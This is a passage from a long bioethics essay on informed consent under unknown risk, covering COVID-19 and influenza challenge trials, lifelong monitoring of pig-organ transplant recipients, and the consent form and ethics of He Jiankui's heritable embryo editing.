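The working group set eight conditions: strong scientific justification, benefits that outweigh the risks, public consultation, coordination with regulators and others, a suitable site, low-risk participants, specialised independent review, and rigorous consent. To deal with unknown risks, it says researchers should infect the first participants one at a time, follow everyone for lasting harm, and fully compensate any harm that occurs. They should also leave "virtually no doubt" that volunteers comprehensively understand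 the potential risks. Volunteers can't understand risks that nobody has discovered, so this rule can require at most that they understand the known risks and know that others may exist.

In one respect, these volunteers were better informed than people who take the first dose of a new drug. As Jamrozik and colleagues pointed out, millions of people had already had the disease. The six men who took TGN1412 had no evidence of how it affected humans.

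### Challenge trials in 2026

The WHO has since issued guidance for challenge studies in any public health emergency, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*. A summary in CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures* lists seven criteria, which are much the same as the eight from 2020 but combine engagement and coordination.

In August 2026 an international consortium led by Imperial College London was recruiting for another COVID-19 challenge study. Imperial's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a plan to give an Omicron variant to up to 38 vaccinated people aged 18 to 50. Only about a fifth of those who attend the first visit are likely to have antibody levels low enough to take part. Participants are paid up to £3,935. The sheet describes the risk of serious illness as very small, and such illness as extremely rare in healthy,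 vaccinated people. Researchers have far more evidence for this than they had in 2021.

Long-term effects are even harder to assess. The last scheduled visit is about 180 days after infection, but Trender and colleagues found a difference in cognitive scores after 360 days. If the new study causes a similar effect, its scheduled visits will end too early to show whether it lasts for a year.

*A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026) reported in September that researchers in Montreal and Halifax were deliberately exposing healthy volunteers to influenza, the first challenge trial of its kind in Canada. Researchers elsewhere have run influenza challenge trials since the 1930s, so these volunteers face fewer unknowns than volunteers in the first COVID-19 challenge trial did.

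### What do volunteers understand?

Most of the evidence about participants' understanding concerns the known parts of a study. *Deliberately infecting healthy volunteers with malaria parasites* reports that all the participants interviewed from a Kenyan malaria trial understood that they would be infected, might become ill, and would receive treatment. Staff had explained the trial to them individually and in detail, and had visited them at home. By comparison, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of clinical trials in general and found that about 75% of participants understood the nature of the study.

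Many of the Kenyan volunteers still found the idea strange. One said it "doesn't make sense" to have an injection that causes a disease instead of curing one. This puzzlement is a good sign because it shows the volunteer had noticed how different the study was from medical care.

How volunteers judge risk is more concerning. After the *E. coli* studies, 20 of 48 participants recalled thinking beforehand that taking part was "not at all risky", and 31 thought so afterwards. A good outcome may have affected their memories, and some may have meant only that they trusted the staff to treat them. But a person who sees no risk at all has not taken in the warning that unknown harms may exist.

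The public seems to accept that volunteers cannot know everything. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* reports a survey of 612 people in Singapore, in which 93% agreed that it is important to understand the risks fully "as far as they are known". Only 38% would consider joining a COVID-19 challenge study themselves.

### Three volunteers who do not know the long-term effects

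Three hypothetical people want to join the London study in March 2021. The staff tell Ana that they do not know the long-term effects. When they ask what this means to her, she says she might have permanent damage of a kind nobody has discovered yet. Ben is told the same thing and can repeat it, but he is certain that a healthy 22-year-old has nothing to fear. Cara is never told, because her form lists only fever, cough and a temporary loss of smell.

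In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp held that people give informed consent when they intentionally authorise something, free from control by others and with a substantial understanding of what they are authorising. They did not require people to foresee everything that will follow, so a person can consent even when there may be harms that nobody can yet describe. Ana understands what the researchers will do, the consequences they can foresee, and that there may be others, so her consent is valid by this demanding standard.

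Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treated consent as a waiver. The researchers have a duty not to infect Ana, and by consenting she releases them from it for this study. People can waive a claim without knowing what will follow. A boxer who enters the ring permits the opponent's punches, though neither knows what injuries will result. If the researchers have honestly disclosed their ignorance, Ana's waiver can cover harms nobody has named. It does not release them from their other duties, such as monitoring her carefully and treating her if she falls ill.

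Cara's consent fails on both accounts, because she does not understand an important fact about what she is authorising and has waived her claim only against a short illness. Mei's parents were in a similar position after hearing that the Shanghai gene-editing trial would be safe for her. Adding "we do not know the long-term effects" to Cara's form would not be enough if the researchers had particular harms in mind. In the COVID-19 study, an honest statement had to mention the lasting symptoms that some patients had already reported.

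The theories give different answers about Ben. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, his consent is probably not valid, because he has a false belief about something that matters to the decision. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in *Preface to a Theory of Consent Transactions* (2010), looked at how the researchers behave. If they treat Ben fairly and reasonably take what he says as consent, they may proceed, even if he has a misunderstanding that they could not have been expected to detect. But the researchers could easily detect Ben's overconfidence by asking him what might happen in ten years.

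Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), argued that what researchers must disclose and what participants must understand are separate questions. Researchers must disclose the unknown risks because withholding them would be a way of controlling Ben's decision. But his consent can be valid even if he understands much less than they disclose. Roughly, he must know that he is giving permission, what he is permitting, and that he is free to refuse. Ben knows that researchers will infect him with a virus for the sake of science, so on this view they may enrol him.

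An advantage of Millum and Bromwich's account is that failing to absorb part of a long form doesn't always invalidate consent. But researchers running a challenge trial have little reason to settle for so low a standard. The London researchers had about 750 registrations for every place, and they needed time to screen people anyway. Ben would not lose a treatment if they turned him away, whereas a dying cancer patient might. They can explain the unknown risks again, and if he still thinks there are none, they can choose someone who, like Ana, understands them.

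### Harms that a person cannot imagine

A volunteer who knows exactly how likely a harm is may still have no idea what living with it would be like. L. A. Paul examined this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Becoming a parent can do both. Paul argued that people cannot decide rationally about such an experience by imagining the outcome and judging how good it would be for them, because they don't know enough to imagine it accurately.

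A long loss of smell may be an example. Ana can learn that it affected 5 people in 18 for six months, but she can't learn from that figure, or from better statistics, how it would feel to barely taste her food or to be unable to smell someone she loves. When the researchers tell her that the long-term effects are unknown, she has neither the odds nor a particular experience to think about.

Paul's argument is about rational choice, and it does not show that Ana's permission is invalid. People validly agree to have children or move to another country without knowing what their new lives will be like. They can also judge that some harms they have never experienced, such as a stroke, are worth avoiding. Researchers could help by arranging for volunteers to talk to people who have lost their sense of smell, although Paul would doubt that a description could replace the experience.

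Paul suggested that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This makes more sense for parenthood than for memory loss, since few volunteers would want to discover what that is like. Most of the reasons for joining a challenge trial concern what the study may do for other people, which a volunteer can judge in advance. Ana may not be able to compare the possible harm with that benefit precisely, but she can decide that the purpose is worth accepting some harm she cannot imagine.

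### Who should volunteer first?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought researchers should be careful about whom they ask as well as what they tell them. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he argued that they should start with the people who best understand the research and most fully share its aim, beginning with scientists themselves. They should turn to people who are poorer, less educated or less free to refuse only when they have no alternative. Jonas thought that using people in experiments risks treating them as things, and that this risk is lowest for participants who have made the research's purpose their own.

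Jonas's rule helps with Ben's kind of mistake. A virologist who hears that the long-term effects are unknown can judge how little evidence there is, and is less likely to take the sentence as a formality. But the virologist knows no more than Ben about a harm that nobody has discovered.

The rule also conflicts with the need to keep risk low, because the most experienced scientists are usually older, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous for older people than for people in their twenties. Jamrozik and colleagues considered young researchers and health workers as volunteers. These people may be especially well informed, but other volunteers may be just as able to consent. Researchers and health workers may also feel pressure to take part, and a junior researcher whose supervisor runs the study is hardly a free volunteer in Jonas's sense.

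People outside science can also share the aim. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* reports a large survey of people who expressed interest early in the pandemic. Their motives were consistently altruistic, and they showed no particular sign of poor risk perception or economic vulnerability. This is some evidence that researchers can satisfy the second half of Jonas's rule without recruiting their colleagues, although expressing interest is much easier than being infected and spending 17 days in quarantine.

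People with medical training are not always the most willing to take part. Kestelyn's *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (September 2026) reported that medical and public health students in Vietnam found challenge studies less acceptable than ordinary clinical trials. Their willingness to join was associated with protections that included access to rescue treatment and long-term compensation for harm. These students, whom Jonas would have recruited among the first, wanted protection against what might happen later as well as information about it.

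### Is there a risk that consent cannot justify?

Eyal and colleagues accepted that a study might need to stay below some maximum risk even if it was extremely valuable and the volunteers were willing. A researcher who infects a volunteer is responsible for that act, whereas climbers can take a similar risk without a researcher's involvement. This difference is one reply to the objection that such a limit seems paternalistic when adults may climb dangerous mountains for a lesser cause. Volunteers also usually have to rely on the researcher's account of the evidence, and a death could damage public trust in research and make later studies harder to run.

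In *Limits on Risks for Healthy Volunteers in Biomedical Research* (2012), David Resnik proposed that healthy volunteers should not normally face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death, permanent disability or severe illness. He allowed a slightly higher risk for research on a compelling public health problem. The working group estimated that 1% of infected young adults would need hospital care, which is at Resnik's normal limit, although screening probably brought the volunteers' risk below it.

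Reviewers cannot apply a 1% limit to a risk that nobody has quantified. If they counted the risk as zero, the limit would not protect participants from it, but they would have to reject nearly all first-in-human research if they counted every unknown risk as unacceptable. They can sometimes estimate an upper bound instead. If 10,000 infected people have gone a year without a particular injury, its risk over that year is probably below 3 in 10,000. In March 2021, reviewers could make such estimates for the first months after infection, but not for the next ten years.

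The 2016 WHO rule does not require a risk estimate because it is based on the kind of disease. A long and uncertain delay before illness appears counts against a trial if there is no treatment, however small investigators believe the risk to be. Taken strictly, this could exclude every new infection, because nobody has had time to find out whether it causes late effects. It would be more reasonable to ask how much of the unknown risk the study adds. In early 2020, many volunteers would have faced much the same long-term risk by catching COVID-19 outside the study. If a new virus were not spreading, joining would expose volunteers to all of that risk, so an ethics board would have good reason to refuse the study even if every volunteer understood the risk as well as Ana.

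## Can a transplant recipient sign away the right to withdraw in order to protect others?

Volunteers in a challenge trial can accept unknown risks for themselves, but not for their neighbours. The COVID-19 researchers could largely avoid this problem by keeping volunteers in quarantine. Quarantine would not work for someone who receives a pig organ, because an infection from the organ might take years to appear. Health officials have therefore proposed monitoring recipients for life, and some ethicists want recipients to promise in advance never to refuse it.

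Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from an animal into a person. It interests surgeons mainly because human organs are scarce. According to The Hastings Center's *Ethical Considerations for First-In-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials*, more than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, about 90,000 of them for a kidney. Researchers edit the genes of the donor pigs so that the human immune system is less likely to destroy the organ.

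### How a pig organ could endanger other people

People already catch diseases from farm animals and pets, but a transplant makes infection easier. It places living pig tissue inside the body, past the barriers that normally keep germs out, and the recipient takes drugs that weaken the immune system. A virus that adapted to human cells under these conditions could spread to the recipient's family, hospital staff and strangers.

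In a 2001 guideline, the U.S. Public Health Service compared this danger to that of HIV. People with HIV can infect others for years before they fall ill, and scientists needed several years to identify the virus as the cause of AIDS. A new infection from a pig organ could likewise spread through the population before anyone noticed it.

The best-known candidates are porcine endogenous retroviruses, or PERVs. Their genetic code is part of the pig's DNA, so breeders cannot remove them by keeping the animals clean. Laboratory experiments in the 1990s showed that PERVs could infect some human cells. Human blood serum normally destroys the virus, but it becomes resistant after passing through human cells once. Scientists also suspected that some measures that protect a pig organ from the immune system might protect the virus too. In October 1997, the FDA halted all trials of pig tissue until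 sponsors had developed tests for PERVs and consent forms that explained the danger.

The evidence since then is reassuring. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that PERVs have never spread to a recipient in any animal study or human trial of pig tissue. No one has found the infection in butchers, abattoir workers or others with heavy exposure to pigs either. Researchers can now inactivate the viruses by gene editing. But all this concerns viruses that scientists know how to look for. *Close contacts of xenograft recipients* (Hurst, 2024) describes the absolute risk of animal infections from these transplants as unknown, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty.

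### Monitoring for life

The Public Health Service wanted recipients to have regular examinations and give samples for storage, possibly for the rest of their lives, even if the transplant failed and surgeons removed it. It also wanted them to report any change of address, stop donating blood, and teach their close contacts how to reduce the risk of infection. After their death, doctors would perform a complete autopsy.

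These demands conflict with the right to leave research at any time, which is a basic element of consent. A participant who leaves a drug trial mostly affects their own health and the researchers' data, but a pig-organ recipient who leaves might allow an infection to spread unnoticed. Surgeons can remove a pig kidney, but a virus that had reached the rest of the body might remain.

Silverman and Odonkor work at the Maryland hospital that performed the first transplant of a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient. In *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation* (2022), they wrote that recipients will in effect be in a clinical trial for the rest of their lives, but concluded that they must keep the right to withdraw.

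### The case for a binding promise

A Ulysses contract is an advance promise that binds a person even if they later want to withdraw it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Under such a contract, a pig-organ recipient would agree before the operation to lifelong monitoring and give up the right to refuse it afterwards. *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial* (Bobier, Hurst and colleagues, 2024) notes that several scholars have argued for suspending the right to withdraw because of the risk to public health.

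The argument starts from fairness. The recipient may gain years of life from the organ, while neighbours and nurses share the risk of infection and gain nothing directly. If that risk is acceptable only with monitoring, the recipient should not be able to take the organ and then stop being monitored. Patients who don't accept these terms can turn down the transplant.

Supporters also argue that a form promising the freedom to leave is misleading if the authorities intend to insist on monitoring whatever the recipient wants, and that it would be more respectful to ask openly for a waiver. This is a good point, but it assumes that the authorities can enforce the monitoring.

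The comparison with Ulysses is also weaker than it looks. He wanted protection from a brief, foreseeable madness. A recipient who refuses blood tests after ten healthy years may have thought carefully, and may have good reasons that nobody could have predicted at the time of the operation. A patient running out of treatments is also in a poor position to bargain over a lifelong promise. Fovargue (2025), in *Governance, Regulation and Public Trust in Xenotransplantation*, reports that some people waiting for a human kidney thought they might feel pressured to join a pig-organ trial if they had no other choice.

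### Who would enforce it?

Suppose a man's pig kidney fails after a year and surgeons remove it. Four years later he feels well and refuses any more blood tests. He signed a promise to continue them, but it is hard to see how the hospital could enforce it. Suing him for money would not reveal whether he was infected. If the hospital refused to treat him, it would lose its best chance of noticing an illness. Taking his blood by force would require a legal power that a consent form is unlikely to provide. Fovargue concludes that Ulysses contracts would work only with resources and legal authority behind them, and that the legality of enforced monitoring is unclear and varies by country.

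The alternative is to rely on health officials' existing powers over infectious disease. A draft report by the US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, *Informed Consent in Clinical Research Involving Xenotransplantation* (2004), explained that officials could detain or quarantine a recipient who refused to cooperate and whose disease seriously and imminently threatened others. But the man in the example has no known disease, and Fovargue points out that public health laws tend to require a confirmed case of a particular illness, not just the possibility of infection.

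The committee had noticed this gap, and recommended that legislatures check whether their laws could deal with a recipient who has no symptoms but does not comply with monitoring, and amend them if necessary. If compulsory testing is ever justified, a law would be a better basis for it than a consent form, because legislators would have to defend it in public and could give recipients a right of appeal. They would also have to allow for testing errors. Pig cells circulating in a recipient's blood can produce a false positive test for PERVs, and Hawthorne and colleagues warn that this could lead to unnecessary isolation or antiviral treatment.

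Most refusals would probably be less dramatic than this one. Silverman and Odonkor cite studies in which 20% to 50% of heart transplant patients did not fully follow their treatment, even though their lives depended on it. Compliance is unlikely to be better when patients have promised to follow rules that protect other people.

Trial staff could respond by choosing patients who seem likely to cooperate, and Hawthorne and colleagues want participants to show that they can manage lifelong follow-up. Silverman and Odonkor object that doctors are not good at predicting who will comply and may exclude poorer patients who have less help at home. They would rather set aside part of the trial budget to support such patients. Hawthorne and colleagues also recommend paying for travel and letting people give samples near home, which would remove some common reasons for dropping out without taking away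 anyone's rights.

### What the Hastings Center researchers recommended

Before the first pig kidney trials began, a team led from The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, spent four years studying how to run them. *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials* (Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon, 2025) draws on an online survey of 142 people hoping for a kidney transplant and on interviews with 28 others hoping for one, 28 transplant experts, and 23 specialists in research ethics, including chairs of ethics boards.

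They rejected the Ulysses contract, in which a participant agrees in advance not to withdraw. In their view, researchers should tell participants that joining the trial means agreeing to monitoring for a stated period, and that its purpose is to protect close contacts and the public as well as the participants themselves. But participants must remain free to leave later and stop the monitoring. If someone who has left develops symptoms that might come from a pig infection, health officials can use their ordinary powers.

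Maschke and colleagues acknowledged that specialists disagree about this, and they did not report how many of the people they consulted supported their answer. The interviews and survey therefore show wide consultation but do not establish a consensus. The main weakness of their position is that officials would act only once symptoms appeared, whereas the comparison with HIV is about infections that spread before then. Their position is much easier to accept if silent infection is very unlikely, as the evidence on PERVs suggests.

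They also opposed making a patient's place in a trial depend on the monitoring of close contacts, because researchers cannot compel people who have not enrolled. Instead, contacts should receive a written description of the symptoms to watch for and the name of someone to call, and be told that some infections could lead to isolation or quarantine.

In their *Checklist for Institutional Review Boards*, Maschke, Gordon and Gusmano ask ethics boards to check whether the consent form explains the consequences of withdrawing, such as the effect on the participant's health and what happens to data and samples already collected. Forms should also explain how withdrawing could affect the people the participant lives with, since monitoring is partly meant to protect them.

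### What patients wanted to know

The team used the 28 patient interviews to write a model consent form. Gordon, Gusmano and colleagues, in *Patients’ Information Needs for Informed Consent*, sorted the patients' questions into five groups:

- infections they might catch from the kidney or pass on to others;
- the risks and benefits of the trial and its effect on their lives;
- what had happened to earlier recipients;
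- practical matters, such as the schedule of tests and what would happen if the kidney failed;
- the pig and its kidney.

Earlier research on such consent forms had not included the last group, patients. They asked about the pig's health, diet and living conditions, how it died, and in a few cases what its name was. Researchers can answer many of these questions. Patients also wanted to know how likely they were to infect their families, and some wanted assurance that their quality of life would improve. Nobody knows these things in a first trial, so an honest researcher could only explain why they are unknown.

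Sixteen other patients then read the model form. Several liked its frankness, though one said they would probably never volunteer after reading it. Most said it would make them uneasy, and some thought people should feel uneasy before such a decision. The patients asked for more detail on how long monitoring would last and what doctors would check their relatives for.

Before reading the form, 2 of the 16 patients (12.5%) felt very or entirely prepared to decide about joining a trial. Afterwards 5 did (31.3%), but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The question also measured patients' sense of readiness rather than their understanding, and someone who has just learned of a serious risk may reasonably feel less ready to decide. None of the 16 was considering a real offer of a pig kidney.

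### What has happened to recipients so far

The first living recipient of a gene-edited pig heart had his operation in Maryland in January 2022 and survived for about two months. The pig came from a herd that breeders had tried to keep free of viruses. It tested negative before the transplant, but tests on the patient soon afterwards found porcine cytomegalovirus, which had been dormant in the pig. According to Silverman and Odonkor, the virus may have damaged the heart, but a reaction to an antirejection drug is another possible explanation.

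This virus does not infect human cells, so it probably posed little danger to the man's family or nurses. It is more worrying that a test designed to find a known virus missed it. The man was also ineligible for a human heart because of his history of not following medical advice, yet protecting other people depended partly on his willingness to keep having tests. The hospital planned extra support for him.

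The first four living Americans to receive gene-edited pig kidneys had no satisfactory alternative, and the FDA allowed their operations outside clinical trials. The table draws on the Hastings Center essay, *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation From the Young Investigator Committee* (Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues, 2026), and *First-In-Human Porcine Kidney Transplant Trial Builds On Expanded Access Success* (Proch, 2026), an interview with the head of the pig-organ company eGenesis.

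| Recipient | How long the pig kidney lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51 days, until the patient's death | Died after a disturbance of heart rhythm |
| Second, who also had a heart pump | 47 days | Died about three months after the transplant |
| Third | 130 days | Returned to dialysis |
| Fourth | About nine months | Returned to dialysis, then received a human kidney |

Infection can threaten the organ as well as the person. The third patient had repeated severe infections, so her doctors reduced the drugs suppressing her immune system, and her body then rejected the kidney.

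In 2025 the FDA approved the first formal trials. Fovargue describes a kidney trial that starts with six patients and may grow to 50, with about six months of close monitoring followed by lifelong follow-up. The other trial starts with four patients. A pig liver outside the body filters their blood, and researchers follow them for a year. Eisenson and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the kidney trial, called EXPAND, had begun. eGenesis has designed another kidney trial, which will count a transplant as successful if the patient stays off dialysis for six months. The company's chief executive told Proch that about two-thirds of people on the waiting list could be eligible.

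Results so far come mainly from the patients treated before these trials. Hawthorne and colleagues found no evidence that any infection had passed from a carefully screened pig to a recipient or a close contact. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If each transplant carried a 1 in 4 chance of infecting the recipient, there would still be about a 6% chance of no infections in 10 recipients. Few people have lived with a pig organ long enough to reveal an infection that takes years to appear. As trials admit more and healthier patients, even a very small risk per transplant matters more to the public.

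### Who should review the risk to outsiders?

Third-party risk is risk that a study imposes on people who are not enrolled in it. The Common Rule gives ethics boards little direction on it, because the rule's test of reasonable risk covers participants but not their partners or nurses. Boards are not supposed to consider long-range effects under the rule, but an infection that a wife catches from her husband during a trial is not excluded on that ground, so a board may consider it.

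In its guideline on xenotransplantation, the Public Health Service asked local reviewers to consider the risk of infection to health workers, family, friends and the wider community. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons considered the draft an unnecessary intrusion by government, whereas some companies thought it left too much to local committees and wanted the FDA to take responsibility. The final version kept local review but made clear that the FDA also regulates these trials.

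Local and national review are both useful. A local board can judge whether the hospital's precautions are adequate and whether patients will understand the form. But it has no special authority to decide how much risk of an epidemic a whole country should accept, and its institution may be eager to perform a pioneering operation. Because infections cross borders, Hawthorne and colleagues propose that an international panel of experts review the science, while national authorities keep the final decision.

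The same problem arises in other research. In 2017, an expert panel convened by American government research institutes considered whether to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, which is usually mild in adults but can severely damage a fetus. The panel concluded that such a trial would be premature, largely because volunteers might infect sexual partners. Volunteers could have consented to a mild illness, but their consent would not have removed the risk to their partners.

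### Do outsiders have to agree?

If consent works as a waiver, as Manson and O'Neill argued, a recipient can release the researchers only from duties they owe to him, so he cannot waive their duty not to endanger his wife. Her consent therefore seems necessary too, but requiring it for the transplant would let her block an operation that might save his life. Hawthorne and colleagues reject such a requirement for this reason, except where the law imposes it.

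Silverman and Odonkor suggest a compromise in which close contacts give their assent, which is less formal than consent, but cannot block the transplant. They would require documented consent from hospital staff, and the hospital would make reasonable arrangements for staff who refuse to care for these patients. The 2004 advisory committee found no legal basis in the United States for seeking consent from third parties unless the study includes them. Fovargue considers the question still open but notes that contacts would have to consent to being monitored.

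People often impose small risks on others without asking permission, for example by travelling with a cold. If the risk is similarly small, telling the wife about it matters more than getting her signature, because she can then take precautions and recognize a suspicious illness. A signature at the start would also leave out anyone the recipient meets later. Both the Public Health Service and the advisory committee therefore expected recipients to inform their contacts, and the committee explicitly included future partners. Having to tell them could intrude heavily on the recipient's privacy, perhaps for decades.

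Strangers can neither consent nor receive a personal warning. The advisory committee considered "community consent" but found it too problematic, and instead proposed continuing public discussion through a national committee. Such discussion does not amount to permission from each person at risk, so these people depend on reviewers to keep the risk low. Reviewers should assume that some recipients will stop coming for tests, whatever they have signed. Researchers should wait for safer pigs or better tests if a trial would be acceptably safe for the public only if every recipient stayed in it.

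## Can parents consent to a genetic change that their descendants will inherit?

Someone who inherits an altered gene from a great-grandparent did not exist when a couple agreed to the alteration, so they had no chance to take precautions, as the wife of a pig-organ recipient can against an infection. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or an embryo and then starting a pregnancy. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had done this and that twin girls had been born.

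### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Ordinary gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) gives the example of Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment approved by the FDA in 2023 that uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If such an edit goes wrong, the damage will probably end with the patient. The benefit will probably end there too, because treated patients can still pass the original mutation to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. The treatment that killed the girl in Shanghai was of this kind, because it targeted her brain and was not heritable.

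A laboratory can edit an embryo by injecting CRISPR into an egg along with the sperm. If the edit works at once, every later cell copies it, including the cells that will make the child's eggs or sperm. But CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses or damages others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and examining every cell would destroy the embryo, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). If a fifth of the cells carried a faulty edit and the clinic tested five at random, it would have a 33% chance of missing the fault. The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring cells tend to be alike and the sample usually comes from the outer layer, which forms the placenta.

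Suppose the child has a faulty edit in one of the two copies of a gene. Each of their children has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. If everyone in the family has two children with a partner who lacks the edit, there will be one carrier per generation on average, and about a 52% chance that at least one of the eight great-grandchildren carries it. The edit may therefore die out by chance. But nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty drug, because every carrier would have to know about it and agree to screen embryos or have no children.

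According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of reversing an edit challenge the long-standing prohibition on heritable edits. Reversal might help a descendant who discovers the edit in time, but it could not undo harm that occurred before birth, and the descendant would have to accept the risks of a second intervention.

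### What the couples in He Jiankui's study read

The study enrolled couples in which the husband had HIV and the wife did not. The team wanted to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, in the couples' embryos. The women's form, titled *Informed Consent*, opens by describing "an AIDS vaccine development project". Shaw (2020), in *The Consent Form in the Chinese CRISPR Study*, compared the form with the team's application to an ethics committee. The application stated plainly that the researchers planned to edit embryos, and it did not mention a vaccine.

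The first page of the consent form does mention editing, in sentences about knocking out CCR5 to give babies "the genotype of the Northern European". The form does not explain what CCR5 is, and most northern Europeans are not immune to HIV. In *"Informed Consent" to edit embryos*, Milne and Middleton judged from standard readability scores that a reader would probably need a university degree to understand the form. Inverse quoted He Jiankui as saying that he had explained it to the parents line by line. His explanation may have made up for some of the jargon, but his word is weak evidence of what the parents understood.

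The couples could have had children without editing and with very little risk of infection, because clinics can wash sperm to separate it from the fluid that carries HIV. The form lists sperm washing as a laboratory step in an annex, but does not present it as an alternative to editing. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* rightly criticizes this omission. The form does discuss off-target effects, which are unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, although the paper says it does not. Article 3 calls them the primary risk of gene editing, says that tests will minimize the chance of serious injury, and concludes that the team is not responsible for them. It does not explain what they might do to a child. The form also does not mention that people without a working CCR5 gene are more vulnerable to some other infections, such as West Nile virus.

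The volunteers signed a statement that they could withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but the terms for leaving depended on the stage of the study. A woman could withdraw freely until ovarian stimulation ended. If the couple left between then and implantation, they would owe nothing, but the team would stop paying. If they left between implantation and 28 days after the birth, they had to repay everything the team had spent on them, up to 280,000 yuan, plus another 100,000 if they did not pay within 10 days. There were exceptions for failed pregnancies and for serious disease in the fetus, but a woman who changed her mind about carrying an edited child would apparently have had to pay. Milne and Middleton put the average cost of an IVF cycle in China at 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, so the maximum debt of 380,000 yuan would have paid for at least 12 cycles. The form capped compensation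 for an injury at 50,000 yuan.

Most of these faults were ordinary deception or unfair terms, and an honest team could have corrected them. It could have called the project embryo editing, explained the alternative, described what stray mutations might do, let couples leave without a bill, and admitted that nobody had ever raised a child from an edited embryo. A mother who knew all this could validly accept the risks to her own body from egg collection and pregnancy. But however the form was worded, the risk of living with the edited genes fell on the twins and perhaps on their descendants, whom the women's form never mentions. Shaw reports that the team claimed in its ethics application to have examined later generations in animals, so it had thought about them.

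In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. The court found that he and two other defendants had no doctor's licence, and a conviction on that ground does not establish what valid consent would have required.

### How far does parental authority reach?

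Parents may consent to surgery and vaccination for children too young to decide. People also affect their descendants' genes when they choose a partner or have an embryo tested. If every choice that affects the unborn required their consent, nobody could choose to have children. Donrich Thaldar, a South African legal scholar, treats heritable editing as part of the reproductive autonomy that his country's constitution protects, so the state would have to justify restricting it.

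But parents are supposed to use this authority for the child's sake. He Jiankui's form asked them for an irrevocable licence to use the baby's photographs, even in advertising, which did not benefit the baby. For the editing itself, American rules on research with children are a useful standard. They allow a substantial risk only if the expected benefit to the child justifies it and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives. The twins' edit would fail this test because people can avoid HIV in safer ways.

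The case for editing is strongest for couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease. Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, based on 19 single-gene disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit, and a 2020 report that found potentially thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry sickle cell mutations. Most other couples at risk can already use embryo testing. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease.

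Even in the rare cases, it is misleading to say that editing saves a sick child. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, noted in 2018 that an embryo before implantation is "not an actual person but a possible person". The couple could leave it frozen, adopt, or use a donor's egg or sperm. Editing gives them a genetically related child without a condition they want to avoid, so the council likened it to infertility treatment. The benefit is real, but it goes mainly to the parents, while the child bears most of the unknown risk.

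### Can a choice wrong the people it brings into existence?

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes it harder to say who would be wronged. Suppose a woman taking a medicine that harms fetuses conceives now instead of waiting three months. Her child has a disability but a good life. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. She seems to have done something wrong, yet this child would not have been better off if she had waited, because they would never have existed.

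He Jiankui's twins have a stronger complaint. His team injected the editing tool together with the sperm. The team could have injected the same sperm into the same eggs without the tool, and presumably the same girls would have been born. If a stray edit makes one of them ill, the injection has harmed her. She would find it harder to object to her parents' decision to enrol, because the study offered IVF and editing as a package. If they had refused it, they would probably have conceived at another time or not at all, so she would probably not have been born.

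A great-granddaughter would have an even weaker claim to have been harmed. She exists only because the edited girl met a particular partner and conceived at a particular moment, and the next two generations did the same. Almost any change in 2018, including not making the edit, would probably have led to different great-grandchildren. So even if the edit gives her a disease, she can't easily show that it made her worse off, as long as her life is worth living.

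Parfit thought that choices that determine who is born could be wrong without being worse for anyone. He held that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this principle, a couple who can have a healthy child through embryo testing should not choose experimental editing.

Seana Shiffrin's reply, in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), has more to do with consent. She argues that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from a worse injury, but not to give him gold, however much he might like it, because he hasn't agreed to that trade. Editing an embryo to make a child taller seems like giving him the gold. Removing a fatal disease seems more like the rescue, but only if the parents would have implanted that embryo anyway,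 because otherwise there would have been no child to rescue.

I find Parfit's principle more useful for a regulator, since it does not depend on identifying a victim.

 
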